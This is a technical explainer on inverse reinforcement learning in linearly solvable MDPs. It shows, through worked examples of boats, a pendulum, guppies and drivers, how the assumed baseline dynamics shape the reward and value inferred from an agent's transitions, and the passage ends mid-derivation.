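# Choosing the uncontrolled baseline when inferring an agent's goals from its state transitions

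## How a ratio of transitions yields a goal, and what the baseline does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program. The result is a reward function, which gives each situation a number measuring how much the agent gains from being in it. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) divide learning from demonstrations into behavioural cloning, which copies the behaviour directly, and IRL, which looks for the hidden objective behind it. Biologists use IRL too. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) applied it to roundworms crawling over a plate with a temperature gradient, to find out which temperatures the worms seek and how they steer towards them.

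Some IRL methods need only a record of the agent's state changes, not of its actions. They compare how often the agent makes a given change with how often the same change would happen if the agent exerted no control. The reasoning is that if the agent makes a change more often than that, the change probably leads somewhere the agent wants to be. The rate without control, called the baseline, rarely comes with the data, so someone has to choose it.

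### States, rewards and values

A state $x$ describes the situation at one moment, for example the position of a boat, the temperature under a worm, or the picture on a game screen. A transition takes the agent from state $x$ to state $y$ in one time step. The observed dynamics, $\pi(y|x)$, are the probabilities of these transitions while the agent acts on its goals. Anyone with enough recordings can estimate them by counting transitions.

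Two quantities describe the goal. The state reward $q(x)$ is what the agent gains per step from being in $x$. The value $V(x)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect from $x$ onwards, minus what it spends on control, with each later step discounted by a further factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For someone going home, a bus stop has a low reward but a high value, because the bus will take them there. Agents move toward states of high value, so we can infer value from their movements and then work out the reward from the value.

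Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and computes good behaviour. Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards make the same behaviour optimal (a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal). Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, stress this ambiguity and remove it by using a special class of decision problem, the linearly solvable Markov decision process (LMDP).

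### A decision problem with a price on control

In a standard decision problem the agent picks an action, such as "go left", and the environment turns the action into probabilities of ending up here or there. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, cut out the middle step. The agent picks the transition probabilities $\pi(\cdot|x)$ directly, and pays for moving them away from the baseline dynamics $b(y|x)$, the probabilities that hold when it exerts no control. Its net gain per step is

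$$q(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{b(y|x)}.$$

The second term, the control cost, is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The baseline $b$ must be positive wherever $\pi$ is, or the cost becomes infinite.

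Todorov illustrates the trade-off with a coin that is fair when left alone. Heads costs the agent 1, tails costs nothing, and the agent may bias the coin. Its best choice is to lower the probability of heads to 0.27, which gives a total cost of 0.38, including the expected cost of heads. Ruling out heads altogether would incur a control cost of $\ln 2 = 0.693$.

An earlier paper, Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, treats $\ln \pi(y|x)/b(y|x)$ as a price that the controller promises to pay if the next state turns out to be $y$. The price is negative for transitions that the controller makes rarer, so the controller receives money when they occur. The control cost is the average price. The log ratio from which an analyst infers the goal is therefore the price of a single transition.

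Many papers multiply the control cost by a constant that sets its weight against the reward. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses the same cost with such a weight. A weight of zero gives the ordinary problem with no control cost, and at an infinite weight only the control cost matters. This report sets the weight to 1, which puts rewards and values in the units of the control cost (nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits) and loses nothing for inference. Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, keeps the constant in the equations, but the method estimates only the constant times the reward and the constant times the value.

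### From the optimal law to the log ratio

The derivation is short. The value of a state is its reward plus the best that the agent can do from there:

$$V(x) = q(x) + \max_{\pi} \sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[\gamma V(y) - \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{b(y|x)}\right].$$

Write $e^{\gamma V(y)}$ for the pull of each destination and let $G(x) = \sum_y b(y|x)\,e^{\gamma V(y)}$ be its average under the baseline. Folding $\gamma V(y)$ into the logarithm turns the sum into

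$$\ln G(x) - \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{b(\cdot|x)\,e^{\gamma V(\cdot)}}{G(x)}\right).$$

The agent controls only the divergence, and a divergence cannot fall below zero. It reaches zero when the two distributions are equal, so the optimal law is

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{b(y|x)\,e^{\gamma V(y)}}{G(x)}.$$

In other words the agent takes the baseline and tilts it towards valuable states. With the divergence gone, the first equation reduces to $V(x) = q(x) + \ln G(x)$. Taking the logarithm of the optimal law and replacing $\ln G(x)$ by $V(x) - q(x)$ gives the identity on which the whole method rests:

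$$\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{b(y|x)} = q(x) + \gamma V(y) - V(x).$$

Uchibe uses the identity in this discounted form. Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the identity has the same form. If the problem also never ends, $q$ is the reward minus its long-run average.

The destination $y$ appears on the right-hand side only in $V(y)$, so the log ratios of two transitions out of the same state differ by $\gamma$ times the difference in value between their destinations. The reward cancels. In Todorov's coin example, the log ratios are $\ln(0.27/0.5) = -0.62$ for heads and $\ln(0.73/0.5) = 0.38$ for tails. They differ by 1, which is the cost of heads. If the coin were bent and landed heads 27% of the time by itself, the same tosses would give log ratios of zero, and the agent would have no visible preference.

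A log ratio of zero at a single state does not prove indifference, though. In one of Todorov's shortest-path problems, all the routes to the goal from one state are equally good. The optimal transitions there match the random walk used as the baseline, so the control cost is zero even though the agent has a goal. The goal can be inferred from transitions at other states, where some routes are better than others.

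For a fixed $b$, Dvijotham and Todorov can say that the observed dynamics determine the reward and the value uniquely (up to a constant added to $V$, which leaves the dynamics unchanged). This improves on the general problem, but it depends on an assumption about $b$. When $b$ is also unknown, the ambiguity returns. A proof discussed below, with the drivers of Yokohama, makes this precise.

### Two ways of supplying the baseline

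Dvijotham and Todorov put $b$ in as a formula. Each candidate value function predicts transition probabilities through the optimal law, and their algorithm looks for the one under which the recorded transitions $(x_n, y_n)$ are most probable. With signs changed from costs to rewards, it maximises

$$\sum_n \left[\gamma V(y_n) - \ln \sum_y b(y|x_n)\,e^{\gamma V(y)}\right].$$

This function has no local maxima besides the global maximum, so the search cannot get stuck at one, and the algorithm never has to solve the forward problem of computing optimal behaviour from a guessed reward. After finding $V$, it computes the reward as $q(x) = V(x) - \ln G(x)$. The full log-likelihood also contains $\ln b(y_n|x_n)$ for every recorded transition, but Dvijotham and Todorov drop these terms because they do not involve $V$. This does not affect the result while $b$ is fixed, but an analyst comparing two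 candidate baselines on the same recordings has to restore them.

Uchibe's method needs no formula. It takes two samples of transitions, one from the agent and one from the baseline, and trains a classifier (by logistic regression) to tell which sample a transition came from. A good classifier contains an estimate of the ratio of the two probabilities, so neither has to be estimated alone. There is one complication. The agent and the baseline may spend their time in different places, and a pair $(x, y)$ can be common in one sample merely because $x$ is. Uchibe therefore estimates a second ratio, $\pi(x)/b(x)$, for the starting states alone:

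$$\ln\frac{\pi(x,y)}{b(x,y)} = \ln\frac{\pi(x)}{b(x)} + q(x) + \gamma V(y) - V(x).$$

If both samples start from the same states in the same proportions, the extra term is zero.

The baseline dataset suits systems whose dynamics nobody can write down, which is most of them. But it makes the assumption about the baseline harder to see, because that assumption lies in how the data were collected rather than in a formula for $b$ that others can read and dispute. A major limitation, according to Uchibe, is that the estimated reward and value "severely depend" on the choice of baseline dataset.

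### Random actions, old data, physics

Uchibe calls the baseline $b$ arbitrary in theory. That is right for designing a controller, because any $b$ defines a legitimate problem with a legitimate solution. It holds for inferring a goal only in the sense that any $b$ produces an answer, and what that answer means depends on the baseline chosen. In practice, people usually choose one of three baselines.

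**Random actions.** Let $P(y|x,a)$ be the probability of reaching $y$ from $x$ after action $a$. Uchibe's standard construction averages it over actions picked uniformly at random. The inferred reward then describes what the agent seeks relative to acting at random. This baseline includes the environment's own tendencies, because the random actions are taken in the same environment. But it also depends on how the actions are listed. In a hypothetical example, a cursor has one button that moves it left and two that move it right, so random pressing moves it left a third of the time. A user who goes left and right equally often gets log ratios of 0.41 for left and −0.29 for right, and so seems to prefer left. Random walks on a graph have the same weakness, because the baseline depends on how the graph is constructed.

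A related shortcut is to assume that all next states are equally likely. Dvijotham and Todorov showed that maximum entropy IRL, a popular method with no explicit baseline, implicitly makes this assumption.

**Data that already exist.** The baseline may be a stock of earlier recordings: a novice's play, other animals, an exploring robot. The reward then answers how this agent's aims differ from the aims of whoever produced the recordings. One can see why by subtracting two copies of the identity. Suppose the earlier data came from an agent with reward $q_0$ and value $V_0$, optimal against the same underlying $b$. The log ratio between the two agents is

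$$\big(q - q_0\big)(x) + \gamma\big(V - V_0\big)(y) - \big(V - V_0\big)(x),$$

so whatever the two have in common cancels. If both avoid cliffs, avoiding cliffs does not appear in the result. That can be exactly what an analyst wants, or a serious trap for one who reads the result as the agent's whole motivation.

**The physics of body and surroundings.** Dvijotham and Todorov include gravity, springs and dampers in the passive dynamics of a mechanical system, and add random noise. Yamaguchi and colleagues use inertia, meaning that a worm already crawling in some direction tends to keep going that way. With this kind of baseline, the reward reflects what the agent spends effort on, beyond what would happen to its body anyway. Of the three baselines, this one gives a reward closest to the everyday notion of a goal, and it is the only one that can be wrong about something beyond the analyst's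 choice of comparison. The noise level is also an assumption. In Todorov's continuous version, the control cost of a push is its squared size divided by twice the noise variance, so doubling the assumed noise amplitude cuts the control cost of the same push to a quarter.

The baseline can also be a reference policy, which gives the probabilities of actions instead of state changes. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) uses an identity of the same kind, with the expert's action probabilities in the numerator and the learning program's in the denominator, plus a term for the randomness of the learner's choices.

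### What a wrong baseline adds

Suppose the true baseline is $b$ and the analyst assumes $b'$. Multiplying and dividing by $b$ inside the logarithm gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{b'(y|x)} = q(x) + \gamma V(y) - V(x) + \ln\frac{b(y|x)}{b'(y|x)}.$$

The last term is the baseline error. It depends on the environment and on the analyst, and the agent's goal has no part in it. (The algebra from here on, and the boats, come from no published source; they are consequences of the identity.)

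What happens to the error depends on its shape. If there are functions $g$ and $h$ such that

$$\ln\frac{b(y|x)}{b'(y|x)} = g(x) + \gamma h(y) - h(x),$$

then the sum has the form of the identity again, with reward $q + g$ and value $V + h$. The fit is perfect and the answer is wrong. An error that cannot take this form cannot pass for reward and value, so it stays behind as misfit: the best available model predicts transition probabilities that differ from the observed ones. Most errors presumably contain some of both.

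A boat on a river shows the first case in its pure form. The river is a row of positions, and at each time step the boat moves one position downstream or one upstream. With the engine off, the current takes it downstream with probability 0.8 and upstream with 0.2. An analyst who has never heard of the current assumes 0.5 and 0.5. The log ratios are $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470$ for a downstream move and $\ln(0.2/0.5) = -0.916$ for an upstream one, the same at every position. Leave out discounting and let $V$ rise by $c$ with every step downstream. The identity then requires

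$$q + c = 0.470, \qquad q - c = -0.916,$$

and the solution is $c = 0.693$, which is $\ln 2$, with $q = -0.223$. There is no misfit at all. The drifting boat looks like one that wants to go downstream.

The false story is internally consistent, so an analyst checking it for inconsistencies would not find one. Suppose the boat is heading for a mooring far downstream and incurs a cost of 0.223 at each time step before it gets there. Against the 0.5/0.5 baseline, its moves have an average control cost of 0.193, which makes the total 0.416 per time step. The boat gains 0.6 of a position per time step on average, so getting one position closer to the mooring takes 1.67 time steps and has a total cost of 0.693, which is the slope of $V$.

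Suppose the boat now runs its engine in the same current, just hard enough to make upstream and downstream moves equally likely, at 0.5 each. With the 0.5/0.5 baseline, both log ratios are zero and the boat appears to have no goal. But with the true baseline, the log ratios are $\ln(0.5/0.8) = -0.470$ downstream and $\ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.916$ upstream, and the value rises by $\ln 2$ with every step upstream.

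| Boat | Baseline used (down / up) | Log ratio, down | Log ratio, up | Fitted reward | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine off, moves 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 (wrong) | 0.470 | −0.916 | −0.223 | rises 0.693 per step downstream |
| Engine off, moves 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.2 (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 | flat |
| Engine on, moves 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | flat |
| Engine on, moves 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.2 (true) | −0.470 | 0.916 | 0.223 | rises 0.693 per step upstream |

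In all four rows the fitted reward is the same at every position, so the preference for a direction appears only in the value. This is because the fit leaves out the discount. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the drifting boat's fitted reward rises by 0.007 with each position downstream, so the false goal appears in the reward map too.

There is another reason to distrust the perfect fit. On a line where every move goes one position up or down, each position gives two log ratios. Their difference determines the value of one neighboring position given the value of the other, and the reward at the current position can then be chosen to account for what remains. An exact solution therefore always exists, whatever the boat does and whatever the analyst assumed, so goodness of fit can't reveal a wrong assumption.

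If the river forms a loop, the wrong baseline produces a poor fit instead of a false goal. Suppose the boat moves around a ring of three positions, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, and the current carries it forwards with probability 0.8 and backwards with probability 0.2. The engine is off, and the analyst again assumes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. The log ratios are 0.470 and −0.916, as before, so each position would have to be worth 1.386 less than the one ahead of it. Around the ring, these differences in value must sum to zero, because each position is ahead once and behind once. They sum to 4.159, so no value function can produce them, with or without discounting. The maximum-likelihood fit gives every position the same value and a reward of zero. It predicts probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 instead of the true 0.8 and 0.2, which lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.193 nats per transition.

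An uneven current produces a mixture of a goal and a discrepancy. Suppose the water runs only at position 1, with 0.8 forwards and 0.2 backwards, and is still at positions 2 and 3. At position 1, the position ahead must then be worth 1.386 more than the one behind, while at positions 2 and 3 the two must be worth the same. A least-squares fit evenly spreads the part that no values can satisfy, leaving a discrepancy of 0.462 at each position, and turns the rest into a goal. Position 2, where the current carries the boat, is worth 0.462 more than position 1, and position 3 is worth 0.462 less than position 1.

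## A pendulum and a grid world with the physics supplied

The method is easiest to apply when the analyst knows the true baseline. Dvijotham and Todorov tested their algorithm, OptV, under that condition. They chose the passive dynamics, computed how an optimal agent would move, and gave OptV both the movements and the formula for the dynamics. Their experiments therefore show how well the method works with a correct baseline. The effect of a wrong baseline has to be worked out separately, and it is simple when the baseline omits a force.

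### Visit counts and a formula

The previous section wrote the function that OptV maximises as a sum over transitions, but one can also write it as a sum over states. Let $A(y)$ be the number of recorded transitions that arrive in $y$, and $D(x)$ the number that leave $x$. The function is then

$$\sum_y A(y)\,\gamma V(y) \;-\; \sum_x D(x)\,\ln \sum_y b(y|x)\,e^{\gamma V(y)}.$$

The first part is linear in $V$. The second part contains logarithms of sums of exponentials, which are convex, so the negative of the expression is convex. Dvijotham and Todorov also tried searching over the exponential of the value instead of the value itself. This makes the problem non-convex, and they found the search slower and prone to local minima.

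The fit uses the recordings only through $A$ and $D$, so it doesn't matter which arrival belongs to which departure. In a long recording of one agent, arrivals and departures at each state nearly balance. The fit then takes from the data only how often the agent visits each state, and all the information about which moves are easy comes from $b$. Suppose one agent always circles three positions clockwise and another always circles them anticlockwise. Both visit every position equally often, so for a given $b$ OptV finds the same values for both. The boat drifting round the ring got a flat value function for the same reason.

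The algorithm uses the baseline again when it computes the reward from the value, as $q(x) = V(x) - \ln G(x)$. Suppose two states can follow $x$, with values 0 and 1, and $V(x)$ is 0.5. Without discounting, a baseline that gives each state probability 0.5 yields $\ln G(x) = 0.62$ and a reward of −0.12. If the baseline leads to the better state with probability 0.8, $\ln G(x)$ is 0.86 and the reward is −0.36. The agent is then more likely to reach the better state without any control, so a lower reward at $x$ is enough to explain the same value.

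### Maximum entropy IRL as the uniform case

Maximum entropy IRL (Ziebart et al., 2008) began as a statistical method. It picks the most random probability distribution over paths that matches the observed visit counts. Dvijotham and Todorov were the first to work out which decision problem an agent would have to be solving to behave that way.

They found the answer by writing down the probability of a whole path in an LMDP. Take a task without discounting that ends when the agent reaches a final state. Each step has the probability $b(y|x)\,e^{q(x)+V(y)-V(x)}$. When we multiply the steps together, the values of the intermediate states cancel, and the value of the final state is just its reward. This leaves

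$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T\,|\,x_0) = e^{-V(x_0)}\;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} b(x_{t+1}|x_t)\;\exp\!\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T} q(x_t)\Big).$$

Maximum entropy IRL makes a path's probability proportional to the last factor alone. The two path distributions agree if the product of baseline probabilities is the same for every path, as it is when $b$ is uniform.

"Uniform" needs some care when states differ in how many neighbours they have. If $k(x)$ next states are equally likely from $x$, the baseline probability of a path is a product of factors $1/k(x)$, which is not the same for every path. Dropping those factors leaves the values unchanged but lowers the fitted reward of $x$ by $\ln k(x)$. On a grid with diagonal moves, a corner has three neighbours and an open cell has eight, so the corner gains $\ln(8/3) = 0.98$ nats on the open cell for no reason but its position. (This correction is a consequence of the path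 formula and comes from no published source.)

Dvijotham and Todorov call the restriction to uniform dynamics particularly problematic for physical systems, because a good controller often exploits how the body moves without control. They cite work on two-legged robots based on passive-dynamic walkers, machines whose legs swing forward under gravity. With a uniform baseline, an analyst would count that swing as control effort by the robot.

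### The grid world

In the first experiment, an agent moves from cell to cell around obstacles. It has one action for each neighbouring cell, including diagonals. An action succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the agent lands in one of the other neighbouring cells, each equally likely. The reward depends only on the cell, and the discount factor is 0.5.

This is an ordinary decision problem, with actions and no baseline, so Dvijotham and Todorov had to construct one. Let $R(x)$ be the ordinary reward of a cell and $r(a)$ the known cost of an action. They look for a $q$ and a $b$ that make every action equally expensive in both problems:

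$$R(x) - r(a) = q(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot|x,a)\,\|\,b(\cdot|x)\big).$$

If there are $k$ actions and $k$ possible next states, this gives $k$ linear equations. The $k+1$ unknowns are the $k$ logarithms of $b(y|x)$ and the difference between $R(x)$ and $q(x)$. The remaining equation is that the probabilities sum to 1.

A baseline constructed in this way encodes the costs of actions, which may be unrelated to the physics. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) shows that in the simplest case, where actions always succeed, the baseline probability of a move is proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$. A move whose cost is one nat higher than another's is therefore 0.37 times as probable.

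In the grid world, all actions are equally reliable and none is penalised more than another. The baseline is uniform over the neighbouring cells. An action then has a control cost of 1.56 nats in an open cell and 0.70 nats in a corner, and $q$ exceeds the ordinary reward by these amounts. To recover the ordinary reward, an analyst has to subtract the control cost from $q$.

Dvijotham and Todorov compared OptV with three earlier IRL methods, whose first authors were Ng, Abbeel and Syed. They gave all four methods the optimal agent's exact visit frequencies, as if the recordings were infinitely long. Abbeel's and Syed's methods recovered the agent's policy, as their theory guarantees, but they do not recover a reward. Ng's method produced a value function quite different from the correct one. OptV's value function was very similar to the correct one, but the expected cost of the resulting policy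 was 6% above optimal on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above optimal on a grid of size 40. Maximum entropy IRL gave the same result as OptV but took about 20 times as long.

That last result is to be expected because the uniform baseline is correct for this problem. No force moves the agent around the grid, so the experiment cannot test how the uniform assumption affects results in a system with forces.

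### The pendulum

The second experiment does include a force. An agent has to bring a pendulum close to upright at low speed, and the state is the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The passive dynamics combine a drift, which includes gravity, with random noise of size $\sigma = 1$. The agent's push acts on the same part of the state as the noise.

Dvijotham and Todorov divided the state space into a 70-by-70 grid and gave the algorithms the optimal transition probabilities. OptV recovered the optimal policy with a relative error below one in a billion. Its average cost was 13.06, compared with 57.21 for Syed's method and 41.15 for Abbeel's.

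An LMDP generated the data, and OptV inverts LMDPs, so a nearly perfect result mainly confirms that the algorithm calculates correctly. The two older methods needed a list of possible pushes. To limit the running time, Syed's method received 70 and Abbeel's only 10, which may explain part of the gap.

A third experiment is closer to what an analyst would face. The pendulum had to behave like a metronome, moving at a speed of 2.5 in either direction, and the algorithms had only 12,000 sampled transitions. OptV did poorly when it used a separate value for every state. A version that built the value function from ten smooth bumps, moving and reshaping them during the search, recovered the function quite accurately.

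All three experiments compare algorithms, and none varies the baseline. Every OptV fit used the problem's own passive dynamics, so the experiments don't show what would have happened if the baseline had omitted gravity.

### Leaving out a force

We can work this out on paper for a simpler system. (The derivation uses the control law from Dvijotham and Todorov but comes from no published source itself.) A particle moves along a line under a force and random noise:

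$$dx = a(x)\,dt + \sigma\,d\omega, \qquad a(x) = -U'(x).$$

The particle tends to slide down into the wells of the landscape described by $U$. Nobody controls the particle. The analyst knows the noise level but leaves out the force, so the baseline is pure noise.

Over a short time $h$ the true movement from $x$ to $y$ is normally distributed around $x + h\,a(x)$, and the assumed one around $x$, both with variance $h\sigma^2$. The log ratio is therefore

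$$\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{b'(y|x)} = \frac{a(x)\,(y-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{h\,a(x)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Only the first term depends on the destination. For a small step it is the amount by which $-U/\sigma^2$ rises between $x$ and $y$. Without discounting, the identity behind the method assigns this term to the value:

$$V(x) = -\frac{U(x)}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The control law gives the same answer. An optimal agent whose baseline is pure noise pushes with $u = \sigma^2 V'(x)$. The analyst sees a drift of $-U'(x)$, takes it for the agent's push, and solves for $V$.

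So the particle seems to want the bottom of the well, and the deeper the well, the more it seems to want it. It also gets a reward map. Keeping the second-order terms gives, per unit of time,

$$q(x) = \frac{U''(x)}{2} - \frac{U'(x)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For a particle on a spring with $U = x^2/2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the false reward is $(1 - x^2)/2$, which is highest at the rest position and negative more than one unit away. The false reward and the false control cost both average 1/4 per unit of time. They balance, as they did for the drifting boat, so an analyst would find nothing odd.

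If the particle does have a controller with a value function, the false value adds to the real one, and the two can cancel. A controller that pushes against the force everywhere with equal strength turns the motion into pure noise, and the analyst then concludes that the controller has no goal, even though it is acting constantly.

On a line, the false value always fits because every force comes from some landscape $U$. In two or more dimensions, a force can also circulate, like the current around the ring, and the circulating part shows up as misfit.

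### Guppies with two baselines

Schafer, Wikle and Hooten (2020) tried changing the baseline on real data in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement*. They applied the same likelihood to 26 films, each showing ten guppies in a tank with a shaded corner for shelter. They described each fish by the angles between its heading and two other directions, the group's average heading and the direction of the shelter. Dividing each angle into 36 bins gave 1,296 states.

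Schafer and colleagues' first baseline made all 1,296 states equally likely at every step. The second was a random walk in both angles with a standard deviation of 90°. In both resulting value maps, the fish seemed to care more about staying aligned with the group than about heading for shelter. The researchers report no substantial difference between the maps, but they note that they tested only two simple models and suggest estimating the passive dynamics along with the values.

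The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Without discounting, as in this study, and ignoring the smoothing, if every state is equally likely to come next, the likelihood is highest when $e^{V(y)}$ is proportional to $A(y)$. The value of a state is then the logarithm of how often the fish were in it. At the other extreme, a random walk with very short steps, the long-run density of the particle above is proportional to $e^{-2U/\sigma^2}$, which is $e^{2V}$, so the value is half the logarithm of the density.

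Changing the width of a random walk therefore mostly changes the height of the map and leaves its peaks where the fish spend their time. A baseline could move the peaks only if it had some tendency of its own, such as a current in the tank that turned all the fish the same way, and neither of the two baselines did.

### Dynamics learned from experience

Usually nobody can write down the passive dynamics of a real body, and the obvious remedy is to learn them from data. Kinjo, Uchibe and Doya (2013), in *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning*, studied how accurate the learned dynamics must be. They worked on the forward problem of control, choosing the reward themselves and computing behaviour from it.

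They began with a simulated pole that had to swing up and stop. They fitted two models of its dynamics from 1,000 samples. One was linear, so it could not correctly represent the effect of gravity, which varies with the sine of the angle. The other added 25 bump-shaped functions, and its remaining error was about the size of the noise. Over 50 trials, the controller based on the better model did about as well as one based on the true dynamics. The controller based on the linear model had a higher total cost but still swung the pole up.

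The next experiment used a real robot, the Spring Dog, which had to drive up to a battery pack it saw through a camera. The models it learned predicted poorly where the battery pack would appear in the image after a turn, but all the controllers still brought the robot almost to its goal within ten seconds. A more complex model did slightly worse than a linear one, possibly because it had fitted the noise in the data.

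A rough model that is good enough for control may not be good enough for inferring goals. The robot probably coped because a controller measures the actual state at every step and can correct its course. An analyst inferring goals has no such correction, so the model's error ends up in the value function.

In Kinjo and colleagues' simulation, gravity accelerates the pole by $9.8\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle from upright, and the noise level $\sigma$ is 4. If an analyst watched this pole swing freely and left out gravity, they would infer a false value of $(9.8/16)\,v\sin\theta$, where $v$ is the angular velocity. The transitions determine this value only up to an added function of the angle, because over a short step a push changes only the velocity. With the pole horizontal, falling at one radian per second would look 1.2 nats more valuable than rising at the same speed. Halving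 the noise would make this difference four times as large.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a general result for the standard models of behaviour in IRL, which assume that the agent acts optimally or nearly so. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. If the analyst's transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, there is no guaranteed bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. Skalse and Abate describe two rewards at distance 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated.

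This is a worst case over all rewards, including those that depend on the action and the next state. Skalse and Abate point out that it might not apply to a narrower class of rewards, and an LMDP allows only rewards that depend on the state. For the particle, halving the omitted force halves the false value. But their measure ignores the overall size of a reward, so even a weak omitted force can cause a large error by that measure. If the agent's goal were much weaker than the force, the inferred reward map would be almost entirely false.

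### Can an agent choose its transitions?

Even with a perfect baseline, the LMDP itself is open to objection. It assumes that the agent can choose any transition probabilities, subject to a penalty, whereas real agents can influence transitions only through muscles, motors or buttons. Garrabe, Jesawada and colleagues (2023), in *On Convex Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Nonlinear, Non-stationary and Stochastic Systems*, name this assumption as a limitation of OptV.

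In the grid world, an agent with ordinary actions reaches the best neighbouring cell with probability 0.9, whether that cell is slightly or far better than the others. An LMDP agent would be more likely to reach the best cell when its advantage was larger, and the inference method relies on this to tell strong preferences from weak ones.

Dvijotham and Todorov expected the objection and gave two replies. First, they argue that being newer doesn't make their formulation less natural, since people often use ordinary decision problems to model a physical world that actually has continuous actions and its own passive dynamics. Second, they say that one can embed an ordinary problem in an LMDP, as they did with the grid world, and usually get a very similar answer. They don't guarantee this, and the embedding requires the analyst to know the cost of each action.

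Dvijotham and Todorov give a stronger reply for physical systems in their later chapter. When noise and control act in the same place, as in the pendulum, an ordinary push shifts the distribution of the next state without changing its shape, while an LMDP agent could also reshape it. They state that this extra freedom makes no difference to the optimal behaviour as the time step shrinks to zero. That largely answers the objection for pendulums and particles, but not for grids, where there is no small time step.

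Garrabe and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the agent choose the probabilities of its actions, which the system then turns into movements. Their method needs a record of both actions and states, which an analyst watching an animal seldom has. The analyst must also specify a baseline of reference probabilities for both the actions and the resulting movements.

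## Drivers in Yokohama and a baseline estimated from the same data

Equations describe how the pendulum moves when left alone, but no such equations exist for a car driver. To infer a driver's goals from a GPS trace, an analyst has to know how someone who found every place equally attractive would drive through the same streets, and nobody can observe such a person. In *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Solvable MDP*, Kohjima, Matsubayashi and Sawada (2017) prove that recordings of real drivers can't supply both unknowns, the reward and the baseline, and then propose a way to estimate them anyway.

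### One set of movements, many explanations

Their example has two states. Set the value of state 2 to zero, and let $p$ be the baseline probability that an agent in state 1 stays there. The optimal law multiplies the odds of staying by $e^{\gamma V(1)}$. Now pick any positive number $K$ and replace the baseline and the value by

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + K(1-p)}, \qquad V'(1) = V(1) + \frac{\ln K}{\gamma}.$$

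The new baseline lowers the odds of staying by a factor of $K$ and the new value raises them by the same factor, so the observed behaviour does not change.

Suppose the agent stays in state 1 three times out of four. Each row of this table explains that perfectly (the numbers come from no published source):

| Baseline probability of staying | $\gamma V(1)$ | Predicted probability of staying |
|---|---|---|
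| 0.25 | 2.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | −1.10 | 0.75 |

In the first two rows the agent likes state 1, in the third it is indifferent, and in the last it is trying to leave a state that tends to keep it there. So the data don't determine even the sign of the agent's preference.

Kohjima and colleagues prove that different pairs of baseline and reward can produce the same optimal transition probabilities. If the reward is zero everywhere, an agent is penalized for deviating from the baseline and gains nothing by it, so it follows the baseline. Any agent's transition probabilities could therefore also come from an agent with no goals whose baseline is those same probabilities. This doesn't contradict Dvijotham and Todorov's uniqueness result, which assumes that the analyst already knows $b$.

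The theorem establishes that there is more than one explanation. Baseline errors that pass for reward and value, like the current behind the drifting boat, give us a whole family of them. (This step and its consequences come from no published source.) Take any function $h$ of the state, and define

$$b_h(y|x) = \frac{b(y|x)\,e^{-\gamma h(y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y b(y|x)\,e^{-\gamma h(y)}, \qquad V_h = V + h.$$

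The change in value cancels the change in baseline, and the reward that goes with the new pair is

$$q_h(x) = q(x) + h(x) + \ln Z(x).$$

Setting $h = -V$ gives $b_h = \pi$, $V_h = 0$ and $q_h = 0$. This is the explanation from the proof, in which the observed behaviour is the baseline and the agent has no goals. With $n$ states, the family has $n-1$ free parameters, because adding a constant to $h$ does not change the baseline. Every member fits the data equally well, however long the recordings are.

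The family doesn't contain every baseline, though. Suppose two junctions both lead to places A and B, and drivers choose A over B at odds of 4 to 1 from the first junction and at even odds from the second. Under a uniform baseline, A would have to be worth both more than B and the same as B, so a uniform baseline can't fit the data. Any baseline that fits must make the odds of A over B four times as high at the first junction as at the second. The recordings are therefore enough to reject some baselines but not to choose among the rest.

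### What a shared baseline identifies

Kohjima and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. First, they use several groups of people, each with its own reward, and assume that all groups share one baseline because the streets are the same for everyone. Second, they place normal priors with mean zero on each value, with variance $1/\alpha$, and on each $-\ln b(y|x)$, with variance $1/\beta$. The method also estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because earlier work had found that results depended strongly on how the analyst set such numbers by hand.

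Sharing does settle something. Divide the transition probabilities of group $i$ by those of group $j$, and the baseline drops out:

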